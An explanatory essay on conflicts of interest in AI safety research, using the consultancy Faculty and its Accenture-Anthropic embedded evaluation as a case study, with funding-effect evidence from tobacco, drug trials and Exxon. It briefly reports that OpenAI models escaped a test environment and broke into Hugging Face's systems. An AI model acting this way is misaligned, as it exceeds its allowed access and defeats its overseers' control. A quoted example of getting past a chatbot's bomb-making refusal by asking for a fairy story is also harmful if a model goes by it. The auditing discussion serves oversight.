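# Can a company produce credible safety research while selling to political and security clients?

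## What would make such research credible, and why does the client matter?

Safety research measures, explains or reduces the harm a technology can do. Universities and charities do some of it, and technology companies do much of the rest, on their own products and sometimes on those of other firms. In artificial intelligence (AI), it often takes the form of red-teaming, in which researchers look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Regulators, journalists and voters rely on the results because they cannot produce them themselves.

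Some companies that publish safety research also sell to political or security clients. A political client is a party, campaign, advocacy group or government office that buys analysis or persuasion for a political end. A security client is a police force, armed force, intelligence agency or interior ministry. The British AI company Faculty, for example, has worked for a referendum campaign, the military and AI safety testers. Such a company may do excellent research, but readers still need a reason to rely on it, and the client's money, secrets and wishes all affect whether they have one.

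A finding is credible when an outsider has good reason to rely on it without repeating the work. A company may report a correct result that outsiders have no good reason to believe. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a similar standard that METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems, applies to its own staff. The standard is whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less if METR published every detail of its staff's possible conflicts, regardless of how confident METR is in its own people.

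### Conflict of interest and bias

A researcher or firm has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose from what a study concludes. The standard account comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as the integrity of research. The conflict exists even if nobody gives way to it. Bias is an effect on the work itself. A conflict does not always produce bias, which can also occur when nobody has a financial stake.

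The committee rejects two replies that people with a conflict of interest often give: that money would never sway them, and that critics should judge the results and leave the finances alone. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and a proper attempt would be slow and intrusive. Most readers cannot judge the results, and the few experts who can may do so only after the damage is done. Many research decisions are close calls with respectable reasons on each side, so a bias can leave no visible error. Even small gifts may influence a decision, and the person deciding may not notice. The interests that can bias research also include promotion, recognition and favours to friends, but policies concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to count.

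Saying that someone has a conflict of interest is therefore a judgement about their situation, and they have no reason to take offence. For the same reason, a single contract cannot show that someone is biased. Researchers detect bias by comparing many studies. The best-known finding from these comparisons, called the funding effect, is that sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than other studies of the same question.

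### What an outsider can check

Readers can accept some claims with very little trust in the firm that makes them. If the firm releases its code and data, or tests a model that anyone can use, a sceptic can rerun the test. That isn't possible when the model is unreleased, or when a report describes how a system performs in a classified deployment.

In *IBIB* (2026), employees of Iterate.ai, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, ranked eleven systems from other suppliers, several of them competitors. They disclosed the conflict of interest, left their own products out of the ranking and reported that the runs cost $245.99. The test material is private, so rivals cannot repeat the work, even though almost any of them could afford to. The employees concede that outsiders therefore cannot falsify their results.

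This kind of privacy can be justified. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models have capabilities that could help someone cause biological harm, keeps one set of tasks private to the organisation. It compares scores on those tasks with scores on the ones it shares, because a mismatch suggests the shared results may be misleading. It also withholds material that would be dangerous to publish. This secrecy makes the test harder to game, but it also makes it harder to check.

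Openness about method helps even where the data stay private. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian officials ask evaluators to explain what they measured, how, and why those choices suit the purpose, so that readers can tell how far a result applies to other settings. Suppose a firm tests a face-matching system on well-lit portraits and a police force then runs it on street cameras at night. The published accuracy may be honest but a poor guide to how well the system works on those cameras.

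Auditors of the most capable AI models currently have to place a good deal of trust in the companies that develop them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At the top level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice on the lowest level and consider the upper two not yet feasible.

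### The four parts of independence

Readers who can check less of a study must rely more on who did the work and under what terms. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call an evaluation independent when the evaluators use their own judgement to choose methods, interpret results and communicate findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and access. They also require that evaluators can repeat their tests and continue the work over time. For a reader judging a single study, the main questions are who pays, who chooses the question, who controls publication and who has access.

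Payment is the most familiar of the four. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) recounts that scientists with tobacco industry funding were less likely than others to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Payment also includes more than fees. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of free tokens (metered units of model use) that they provide. Bak-Coleman also traces indirect funding from donors who invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may still hope for the next contract. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees.

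Research can mislead through its choice of question even when its findings are correct. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between sedentary lifestyles and obesity, which is real, but focusing on it draws attention away from sugar. In AI testing, Adan and colleagues distinguish the power to set the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from the lesser power to contribute tasks under someone else's rules. Kenya's AI Safety Institute had the lesser power in a 2025 international exercise, where its researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis.

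Editorial control is the power to decide whether, when and in what words a finding appears. Four Meta employees have alleged to the US Congress that the company deleted and edited evidence of harm to children using its virtual-reality products; Meta says any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite the case and add that scientists inside technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. SecureBio, by contrast, lets developers read a report in advance and mark confidential business information for redaction, but does not let them remove an unfavourable result.

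Outside evaluators did not get adequate access in a 2026 investigation at OpenAI. The company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The research groups METR and Redwood Research sent evaluators to work at OpenAI for six days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

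These parts of independence rarely occur together. A company's own researchers have the best access but the weakest control over publication, while outsiders with no stake in the result often have too little access to judge the risk. Strength in one part does not make up for weakness in another. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests but did not control the resources for running them were at most partially independent.

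### Three arrangements between firm and client

"Safety research by a company with a military contract" can describe three quite different relationships.

In own-product research, the firm studies a product it sells to the client. For example, a company might publish accuracy tests of the face-recognition software it supplies to the police. The company pays for the study, chooses the question, controls the write-up and holds the data, and it could lose the sale if the results are bad. This is the clearest conflict of interest of the three, but it also gives researchers the fullest access.

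In evaluation of others, the firm tests models it did not build while serving the political or security client in another line of business. A bad result need not hurt the firm, but it might if the client has already bought the model under test, wants to buy it, or would like to see its maker embarrassed. The client then has a stake in the finding, much as a competitor can. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives an example involving a competitor. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that the AI research company Goodfire would assess it from inside, and Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had invested in Goodfire the year before. That is a conflict of interest, even though the announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire and nothing suggests that the investment has affected Goodfire's work.

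Current rules for evaluators mostly concern their ties to the company they are testing. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter about evaluators who work inside developers, opposes any other significant business with those developers and any payment that depends on findings. An evaluator whose largest customer was a defence ministry could meet both conditions. Only the letter's more general demand, that evaluators disclose and mitigate potential conflicts, would cover that relationship. Brundage and colleagues want a broader standard, under which auditors are free of "commercial or political influence".

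Commissioned research is work the firm does for the client, who pays for it, usually sets the question, and may own or classify the findings. Its credibility depends heavily on what the client wants to know. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office, a public regulator, on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. A regulator has good reason to want an accurate answer. A campaign that commissions a study of its opponent's misleading advertisements, by contrast, already hopes for a particular result.

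### How these clients differ from other customers

All of this applies whoever the client is, but political and security clients add further difficulties, beginning with secrecy. A commercial client may insist on confidentiality, but an army can classify the whole deployment, and the supplier can withhold further details as trade secrets. The supplier can then make claims that nobody is free to contradict. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that favours a moratorium on military AI until developers can show it to be safe, argues that this combination shields such systems from independent scrutiny. It writes that only the providers of Lavender and Gospel, AI systems used to select targets in Gaza, know the details of the systems' evaluations.

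A state can also reward and punish a supplier in ways that no shop can, because it buys on a large scale and writes the rules under which the supplier trades. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies pitching ideas to the US administration to keep federal contracts flowing. Safety measures and sales were discussed together, in private. A firm that depends on a government's goodwill can work out which findings would be unwelcome without any official threatening it.

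Unlike an ordinary customer, who wants a product that works, a political campaign wants to win, and it may use research on how people can be misled to mislead voters. Readers who dislike the client also have a reason to dismiss the findings. Even evaluators without political clients can be distrusted for their affiliations. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded a good deal of AI safety work.

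For safety research, the most important difference between political or security clients and ordinary customers is who gets hurt. If a kitchen appliance burns its owner, the owner complains, sues or buys another brand, and the maker learns of the fault. But the person police wrongly arrest after a false match, the voter who sees a deceptive message and the civilian near a target are not the customers. They cannot take their business elsewhere, and the client may never pass on their complaints. A firm can fully satisfy its client while the harm continues, so a study that measures success by the client's standards may leave out the harm.

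### The case for such clients

The counterargument is that a buyer has different incentives from a seller. Tobacco companies paid for research on products they wanted to sell, whereas an army pays for research on equipment it means to use, and its own soldiers may die if that equipment fails. The army therefore has strong reasons to learn of defects early, and a supplier that hides them risks losing the contract. Even the AI Now Institute, a critic, accepts that defence engineering has always needed methods that tie safety evidence to a specific claim about a specific use. The buyer can also pay for testing that no academic grant would cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to use their buying power by writing audits into their purchasing rules, with especially strong requirements in fields such as health and defence.

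Governments also bring access and expertise. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both state bodies, tested some models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed. Specialists in chemical or biological weapons work largely on material that developers and governments do not publish, and a firm that refused all security work would lose much of its contact with these specialists. Similarly, in medicine, the National Academies committee credits ties between researchers and industry with important benefits, especially new tests and treatments, and aims to manage the conflicts without ending the ties.

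The argument is strong for failures that would hurt the client, such as a sensor that jams or a model that leaks secrets. It is weaker for failures that mainly hurt other people, such as the wrongful arrest of a passer-by, which does little harm to the police force. It is weakest for political persuasion, where the client may want an effect that a safety researcher would count as harm. The argument also supports the quality of the research better than its credibility. An army may know exactly how well its system works, but while the tests stay classified, the public can only rely on the supplier's word.

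## How did one firm come to serve a referendum campaign, the military and AI safety testers?

Faculty, a London consultancy, has belonged to the global consulting company Accenture since March 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, chose Faculty's team as its first embedded evaluator, an outside tester that works inside the developer with access like an employee's.

The physicist Marc Warner and two colleagues founded Faculty in 2014 as ASI Data Science. It began by retraining scientists with doctorates for jobs in industry, then moved into consulting, and took its present name in 2019. It resells other developers' AI models, notably OpenAI's, and advises governments and companies on how to use them, according to *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025), the Guardian report that made the company's military work widely known. Faculty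 doesn't build large AI models itself.

### From Vote Leave to the health service

In 2016 ASI analysed data for Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. Dominic Cummings, who directed the campaign, later credited physicists and data scientists with helping it decide which voters to target. This was work for a political client, not safety research, and it ended with the vote. It matters here mainly because Cummings went on to become chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, and during the pandemic he gave government work to Faculty and brought Warner into meetings of the government's scientific advisory panel. Critics therefore have reason to ask how Faculty won its contracts, though this history is not evidence that anyone awarded them improperly.

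Faculty's best-known campaign client is Vote Leave. A lack of known campaign clients since then does not establish that the company has given up political work. A published rule on which campaigns it accepts would be better evidence.

The company already had a security client before the pandemic. In February 2018 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, announced software that ASI had built with £600,000 of public money to recognise propaganda videos made by the armed group Islamic State. According to the published figures, the software detected 94 per cent of the group's videos and wrongly flagged 0.005 per cent of other uploads. This was research on ASI's own product, and the company did not release the software or the test videos for others to try.

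The figures may well have been right, but they were hard for an outsider to interpret. The share of alarms that are false depends on how much propaganda people upload, which cannot be worked out from the two percentages. On a site that receives five million videos a day, an error rate of 0.005 per cent produces about 250 false alarms. If 100 of the day's uploads were propaganda, the software would catch 94 of them, and human reviewers would have to pick those out from 344 flagged videos. If only ten were propaganda, the reviewers would find about nine among roughly 260.

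In 2020 Faculty helped the National Health Service (NHS) assemble pandemic data and forecast demand for hospital beds. The news site openDemocracy and the legal campaign group Foxglove obtained a copy of the contract that June, after threatening to sue, and put its value at more than £1 million. A month earlier, the Guardian had counted at least seven government contracts for the company over eighteen months, together worth almost £1 million. By January 2025 Faculty's government contracts totalled at least £26.6 million, including work for the NHS and the departments of health, education and culture, according to the Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI*.

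Government was clearly an important customer for a company with annual sales of about £32 million. But the £26.6 million is a total from several departments over several years, so it can't be compared directly with the 10 or 15 per cent of yearly fees that other professions treat as a warning sign. That comparison would require Faculty's annual income from each department.

### A defence unit and a safety contract

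Faculty's managers had begun to debate the ethics of military work by 2019, a year after staff protests led Google to withdraw from a Pentagon drone project. In 2021 they hired Andrew van der Lem, a former senior civil servant, to explore the defence market. Coulter (2025) reports in *Faculty AI’s defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech* that the unit he built had grown to about 70 people within four years. Coulter calls this more than a fifth of the staff, but the article's total of 400 would make it about 18 per cent.

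Some of Faculty's early defence work had little to do with weapons. Faculty tried AI on six projects with the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, a unit of the Ministry of Defence. One project reduced the bandwidth satellites used by working out how often they needed to send information back to Earth. Other work was closer to the battlefield. On 27 November 2023, Hadean, a British simulation software company, announced a partnership with Faculty on AI for defence and security (Hadean, 2023). Hadean later described joint work on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and exploring how drones might operate in swarms.

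The British government launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in the same month. Faculty did some of the institute's model testing from 2023. In November 2024 it won another contract from the institute, to survey how people use large language models for criminal or otherwise harmful purposes. The results were meant to inform the institute's own work on safeguards.

Like a regulator, the client that commissioned this research wanted an accurate answer and employed specialists who could question a contractor's methods. The public usually sees only what such a client decides to publish.

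Faculty also worked for OpenAI, one of the developers whose models the institute tests. When OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, it named Faculty among the organisations that had red-teamed the model. The *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document issued with the model, reports the findings of two other testers, METR and Apollo Research, under their own names. It does not report Faculty's contribution separately, so a reader cannot tell which weaknesses Faculty's staff found, how serious they thought them or what OpenAI did in response. The British and American institutes also tested a version of o1. OpenAI left their evaluations out of the card, but the institutes published their own account.

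By the end of 2024, Faculty was reselling OpenAI's models, had helped OpenAI test one of them, and was doing research for the public body that independently examines OpenAI's models. Faculty's military work attracted far more attention than its commercial tie to OpenAI, but the tie is more directly relevant to whether its test results might favour a developer.

### The dispute of January 2025

The Guardian published its report on 7 January 2025, more than a year after Hadean had announced the partnership. Natalie Bennett, a Green Party member of the House of Lords, objected that one company was taking many government AI contracts while also testing models for the government's safety institute. She described this as being both poacher and gamekeeper. Her party also wanted a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

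The Guardian also had a conflict of interest. Its owner, the Scott Trust, held a minority share in Faculty through an investment fund, a disclosure that Times of Chitral's *Concerns Raised Over Faculty AI's Work with Defense Industry* (2025) repeats. This makes the Guardian's report somewhat easier to believe, because it could harm a company in which the newspaper's owner had invested.

Bennett's charge concerns Faculty's position, and she did not identify a test result that the company had altered, softened or held back. The drone work does not obviously give Faculty a reason to misreport how easily criminals can misuse a chatbot, since a defence ministry would generally want to know that. Van der Lem gave Coulter the example of a model that refuses to explain how to build a dirty bomb until someone asks for the explanation as a fairy story, and called it one of the dangers that people need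 to defend against.

The interests diverge more on whether language models are reliable enough for military use, which Faculty's defence unit sells as a service. Van der Lem called them an important part of what militaries have available, and suggested asking the models how local farmers might react to a tank crossing their fields, or what would follow from blockading a bridge. Research showing that models answer such questions poorly would be unwelcome to the people selling the service, but the officers relying on the answers would badly need it.

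The government replied to the charge by saying that Faculty builds no model of its own. This answers one worry, because Faculty could not gain as a developer might by marking down rivals' models or passing its own. But a company can have a stake in a model it didn't build. Hadean's announcement describes Faculty as OpenAI's first implementation partner, and a severe public finding about OpenAI's models would have made part of what Faculty offered harder to sell. Faculty's incentive to avoid such a finding depended on how easily it could change supplier. It had some room to do so, since by March 2025 it had also formed a partnership with Mistral, a French developer. A reseller also has a reason to find faults early, because its clients will complain to it when a model fails.

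Faculty said it had strict ethical policies and internal processes, followed the Ministry of Defence's ethical guidelines on AI, and had worked on AI safety for a decade, including against terrorism and child sexual abuse. That experience is relevant to its competence, but its ethics process is harder to assess because Faculty would not discuss whether it was working on drones that could apply lethal force. It cited confidentiality agreements, although the Guardian understood that its work with Hadean did not include weapons targeting. An ethics process also mostly governs which projects a company accepts, while the credibility of a safety test depends more on who can change the report. A company could choose its clients scrupulously and still give them full control over the report.

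Van der Lem argued that the armed forces keep the country safe and cannot benefit from new technology if the companies that understand it stay away. Faculty works only for countries allied with the United Kingdom, and employees may opt out of defence projects. He estimated that dozens would opt out, and said nobody had left or threatened to leave over the issue. When Coulter asked about the Guardian story, van der Lem replied that many people had treated it as an advertisement for a British company helping to protect Britain.

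Anyone who thinks democracies need capable armed forces will find much of this persuasive, and the opt-out gives staff meaningful protection. But the argument is an incomplete defence of the safety research. The opt-out does not separate the people who test models from the people who sell to armies, and both still depend on the company's income. Van der Lem's remark about the advertisement also shows that a reputation for defence work can attract customers, which gives the company a reason to protect that business.

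### The research that outsiders can check

Faculty has published safety research that readers can judge without relying on its word. Much of it concerns explainability, the attempt to work out why a model gave a particular answer. In *Asymmetric Shapley Values* (2020), Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige start from a standard method that shares out credit for a prediction among the facts the model used. Imagine revealing those facts to the model one at a time and noting how far each one moves the prediction. Because the result depends on the order, the method averages over all possible orders. With *n* facts, the credit for fact *i* is:

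credit(*i*) = (1/*n*!) × the sum, over all *n*! orders, of [prediction once *i* is revealed − prediction just before]

Frye and colleagues replace the equal weights of 1/*n*! with weights that can favour some orders and exclude others. An analyst who knows that one fact causes another can count only the orders in which the cause comes first. This can also help detect discrimination. Suppose a university's model appears to favour men, and the university replies that women applied to more competitive departments. The analyst can reveal the department first and then check whether sex still changes the prediction. If it does, the choice of department doesn't fully explain the gap.

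A companion paper, *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (2021), identifies a flaw in the usual way of making these calculations. To estimate what a model would predict without a given fact, common software replaces it with values from other people's records, as if the facts were unrelated. That can produce impossible people, such as a married six-year-old. Frye and colleagues show that the resulting explanations can be wrong and can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. An analyst preparing a company's fairness report could therefore follow normal practice and still miss discrimination. The paper proposes two ways to keep the combinations of facts realistic.

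Faculty's researchers also worked on the safety of systems that learn by trial and error. *Parenting* (2019), by Frye and Feige, describes a method in which a human guides a learning agent through unfamiliar situations and later judges recordings of its behaviour. They tested the method in small grid worlds that DeepMind researchers had designed to provoke known failures, such as exploiting a badly written reward or causing damage on the way to a goal. The method avoided those failures, but the settings were much simpler than those modern AI agents face.

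The credibility of these papers depends little on Faculty's client list, because a sceptic can check the mathematics and rerun the experiments on public data. Faculty did have a commercial interest in the subject. It sold explainable AI to its clients, and each of the three papers presents a Faculty method as an improvement. That interest might have influenced which questions its researchers chose, but it doesn't affect whether their proofs are correct.

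The papers are weak evidence, however, of how the company behaves when a client has something at stake. The researchers did most of this work before the defence unit existed, and none of the papers assesses a customer's product. A client's wishes could matter most in the tests of frontier models, and the results of those tests went to the institute and to OpenAI.

Nothing in the public dispute shows that Faculty's political or military clients affected any of its findings, but the published work doesn't rule it out, because outsiders cannot separate the findings most exposed to pressure from the client's own reports. Settling the question would take a second team's results on the same version of a model, successive drafts of a report, or the contract clauses on publication. Comparing many studies would require far more published test results than a single consultancy has produced.

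### Anthropic's embedded evaluator

Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty on 16 March 2026. Warner kept his role at Faculty and also became Accenture's chief technology officer, with a seat on its group-wide management committee (Accenture, 2026). Julie Sweet, who runs Accenture, said the purchase would help it lead in the "safe, widespread adoption of AI". Most of Accenture's customers want both safety and widespread adoption. Warner now has senior responsibilities for both adoption and safety evaluation, and an evaluator may have to report that a model is not yet safe enough for wide adoption.

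Since the purchase, a reader must also consider Accenture's clients, who include governments around the world, including American defence and intelligence agencies. Faculty's evaluators now share a parent company with a much larger security business than the one van der Lem built.

Six months later Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate its models from the inside, with Faculty leading the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the team will red-team models, test their safeguards and run alignment assessments, which examine whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and question staff. Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to check whether the company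 keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents.

Access on this scale would remove one of the main weaknesses of outside testing. An evaluator who sees only a finished model cannot easily discover that its developer ignored a warning months earlier. The outside evaluators who spent six days at OpenAI in 2026 could not query the model they had come to investigate. A permanent team with an employee's access should do much better, if that access is as broad in practice as Anthropic describes.

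Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters story, describes each company as "committing" at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's wording is weaker, with each company saying it "expects" to invest that much in building capacity for the work. Spread evenly, that would be at least $200 million a year from each company. The figure doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture in fees, how much each company will spend on its own staff and equipment, or what happens if either spends less.

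Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. In the same announcement, it conceded that money from a common pool or from government would be better, but said that neither source yet exists (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). This admission usefully alerts readers to the conflict of interest but does not remove the incentive. Accenture's shares rose 7 per cent in extended trading after the news, which suggests that investors saw the evaluation work as good business and gives Accenture a reason to want the arrangement to continue.

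The two companies already did a great deal of business together. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture set up a joint business group, planned to train 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude models, and launched a product to help large companies adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc describes Accenture as the largest user of Claude Code. In *Global Partner Lead, Accenture*, an advertisement for a job in its sales department, Anthropic calls the relationship one of its most significant partnerships with firms that install technology for other businesses.

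Accenture therefore buys from Anthropic, sells its products and evaluates its models. A finding that Claude was unsafe could disrupt Accenture's operations and embarrass the consultants who had recommended it to clients. Faculty earlier had a similar tie to OpenAI, but on a much smaller scale. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter opposes such ties.

Anthropic presents part of this commercial experience as an advantage, saying Accenture can apply its knowledge of how businesses use AI to its tests. The argument has some merit, since a company with thousands of people working on Claude will find faults that a small research group might never see, and it has good reason to want them fixed. But it would have less reason to press a finding that called for delaying a profitable model, especially if the people at risk were customers of neither company. Anthropic also has its own military contract,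 and that client's wishes might matter too.

The evaluators' ability to resist such pressure depends on terms that were still unsettled in September 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that many details remained to be worked out and that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. To judge the arrangement, a reader would need to know whether Faculty can publish a conclusion over Anthropic's objection, who can end the contract and on what grounds, and whether the evaluators' pay or promotion depends on Accenture's sales of Claude.

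## What happened to research in tobacco, medicine and environmental science when industry paid?

A single consultancy publishes too few test results to show a pattern. In tobacco, medicine and climate science, researchers can compare hundreds of studies done with and without industry money. They can sometimes also compare what a company published with what it told a regulator or its own managers.

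### Reviews of passive smoking

In 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences each concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease. Review articles, which summarize research for doctors and officials, continued to disagree. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 English-language reviews from 1980 to 1995. Two trained assessors scored the quality of each review without knowing who wrote it or what hypothesis the study was testing. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew the author had received industry money or taken part in industry-sponsored activities.

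Thirty-nine of the reviews, or 37 per cent, concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and affiliated authors had written 29 of the 39. Barnes and Bero then used logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with a yes-or-no outcome when the others are held fixed. Affiliation was the only factor clearly associated with finding no harm. The odds of that finding were 88.4 times as high for reviews by affiliated authors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 16.4 to 476.5.

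The sample was small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, although even the bottom of the range is large. The study is weaker evidence that quality made no difference. Bero reprints the full regression in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. The odds ratio for quality is 1.5, with an interval from below 0.1 to 67.5, so quality could have had a large effect in either direction.

Many reviews of passive smoking appeared in the proceedings of scientific meetings. Eleven meetings on the topic published proceedings between 1965 and 1993; the industry sponsored six, and none used peer review. Bero and her colleagues compared 297 articles from these meetings with a random sample of 100 journal articles. They found that 46 per cent of the meeting articles took the industry's position that the smoke is not harmful, compared with 20 per cent of the journal articles. Only 22 per cent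 of the meeting articles named their source of funding, compared with 60 per cent of the journal articles.

Lawsuits later forced the companies to release millions of internal documents, which help explain these numbers. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a German laboratory, INBIFO, and its executives in the United States decided which of the laboratory's results to publish. They allowed publication of a study linking lung cancer to green tea, but held back evidence that the smoke rising from the end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke the smoker inhales.

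Three tobacco companies also founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, which awarded grants in two ways. Scientific advisers reviewed projects worth about $11.2 million between 1989 and 1993, and 70 per cent of these concerned pollutants other than tobacco smoke. A board of tobacco executives chose another $4 million worth, of which almost two-thirds concerned second-hand smoke. The scientists' involvement lent the centre respectability, while the executives chose many of the projects on second-hand smoke themselves.

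Bero's work also had sponsors, the American Cancer Society and a University of California programme on tobacco-related disease. Both had reason to welcome findings against the industry, but anyone can check her account against the released documents. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, a survey of publication records, reports that the industry's involvement in research is increasing.

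### Odds and risks

The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, while a risk ratio divides the percentages. An odds ratio of 88.4 therefore does not mean that affiliated authors were 88 times as likely to find no harm.

A table in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* shows how far apart the two can be. It covers 409 trials with industry funding and records how many produced a result that favoured the sponsor:

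| Who paid | Favoured the sponsor | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry alone | 279 | 24 | 303 |
| Industry and others | 85 | 21 | 106 |

odds ratio = (279 ÷ 24) ÷ (85 ÷ 21) = 11.6 ÷ 4.0 = 2.9

risk ratio = (279 ÷ 303) ÷ (85 ÷ 106) = 0.92 ÷ 0.80 = 1.15

Both figures are correct, but 2.9 is a ratio of odds. It does not mean "nearly three times as likely", since the percentages are 92 and 80. Odds ratios differ most from ratios of percentages when the outcome is common, as it was here.

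The same reasoning sets an upper limit on the tobacco result. Authors without known industry ties wrote at most 77 of the 106 reviews, including 10 of the 39 that found no harm. At least 13 per cent of their reviews therefore found no harm. Even if every review by authors with industry ties had found no harm, the unadjusted risk ratio could not exceed 100 ÷ 13, or about 8. That is still far larger than any ratio researchers have found across medicine as a whole.

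### Drug and device trials

Medicine suits this kind of measurement because most trial reports name their funders, and trials in one area are often similar enough to combine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* compares the method to a medical study in which industry money is the treatment and research integrity is the outcome. The largest review of this kind is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combines 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials.

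Cochrane reviewers found that trials sponsored by manufacturers were more likely than others to report that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent trials had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.34, interval 1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

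The Cochrane reviewers' estimate for reports of a product's harms is the most relevant to safety research, but also the least certain. They found a ratio of 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, based on only four papers. Sponsored trials may report harms much as others do, or they may make products look considerably safer than they are. The search ended in 2015, so the review doesn't cover more recent trials.

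Drinks manufacturers seem to have had a similar influence. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

To get a new drug approved in the United States, a company must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including those that failed. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the versions in medical journals.

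The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the drug look successful, and only three were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every published report would therefore have seen 51 trials, of which 48 (94 per cent) appeared positive, whereas the FDA judged only 51 per cent of all 74 trials positive. The published reports also overstated the drugs' average advantage over a placebo by 32 per cent.

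Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise in an update with the same main title, using 30 trials of four newer drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. By then, journals and US law had begun to require companies to register trials. Journals accurately reported seven of the 15 trials that were not positive, or 47 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs by the update's slightly different count. Journal articles overstated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standard scale, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

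The improvement is encouraging, but it depends on the decisions of very few companies. Five of the six unpublished trials tested a single drug, vilazodone, and reporting on the two newest drugs showed no bias. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration in the newer group disappeared. They studied whether the drugs worked and did not check whether journals fully reported their harms.

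### Exxon's scientists and its advertisements

Scientists at the oil company Exxon began warning its managers about global warming in the 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared the scientists' forecasts with the temperatures that followed. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers and found 16 projections, in seven memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with outside collaborators, and reported the other four from other people's work.

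Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if it matched observed warming within statistical uncertainty. They tested warming over time and warming relative to the change in its drivers, so that a good climate model would not fail because of a bad guess about future emissions. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate. On average, the projections forecast warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched those of university and government scientists.

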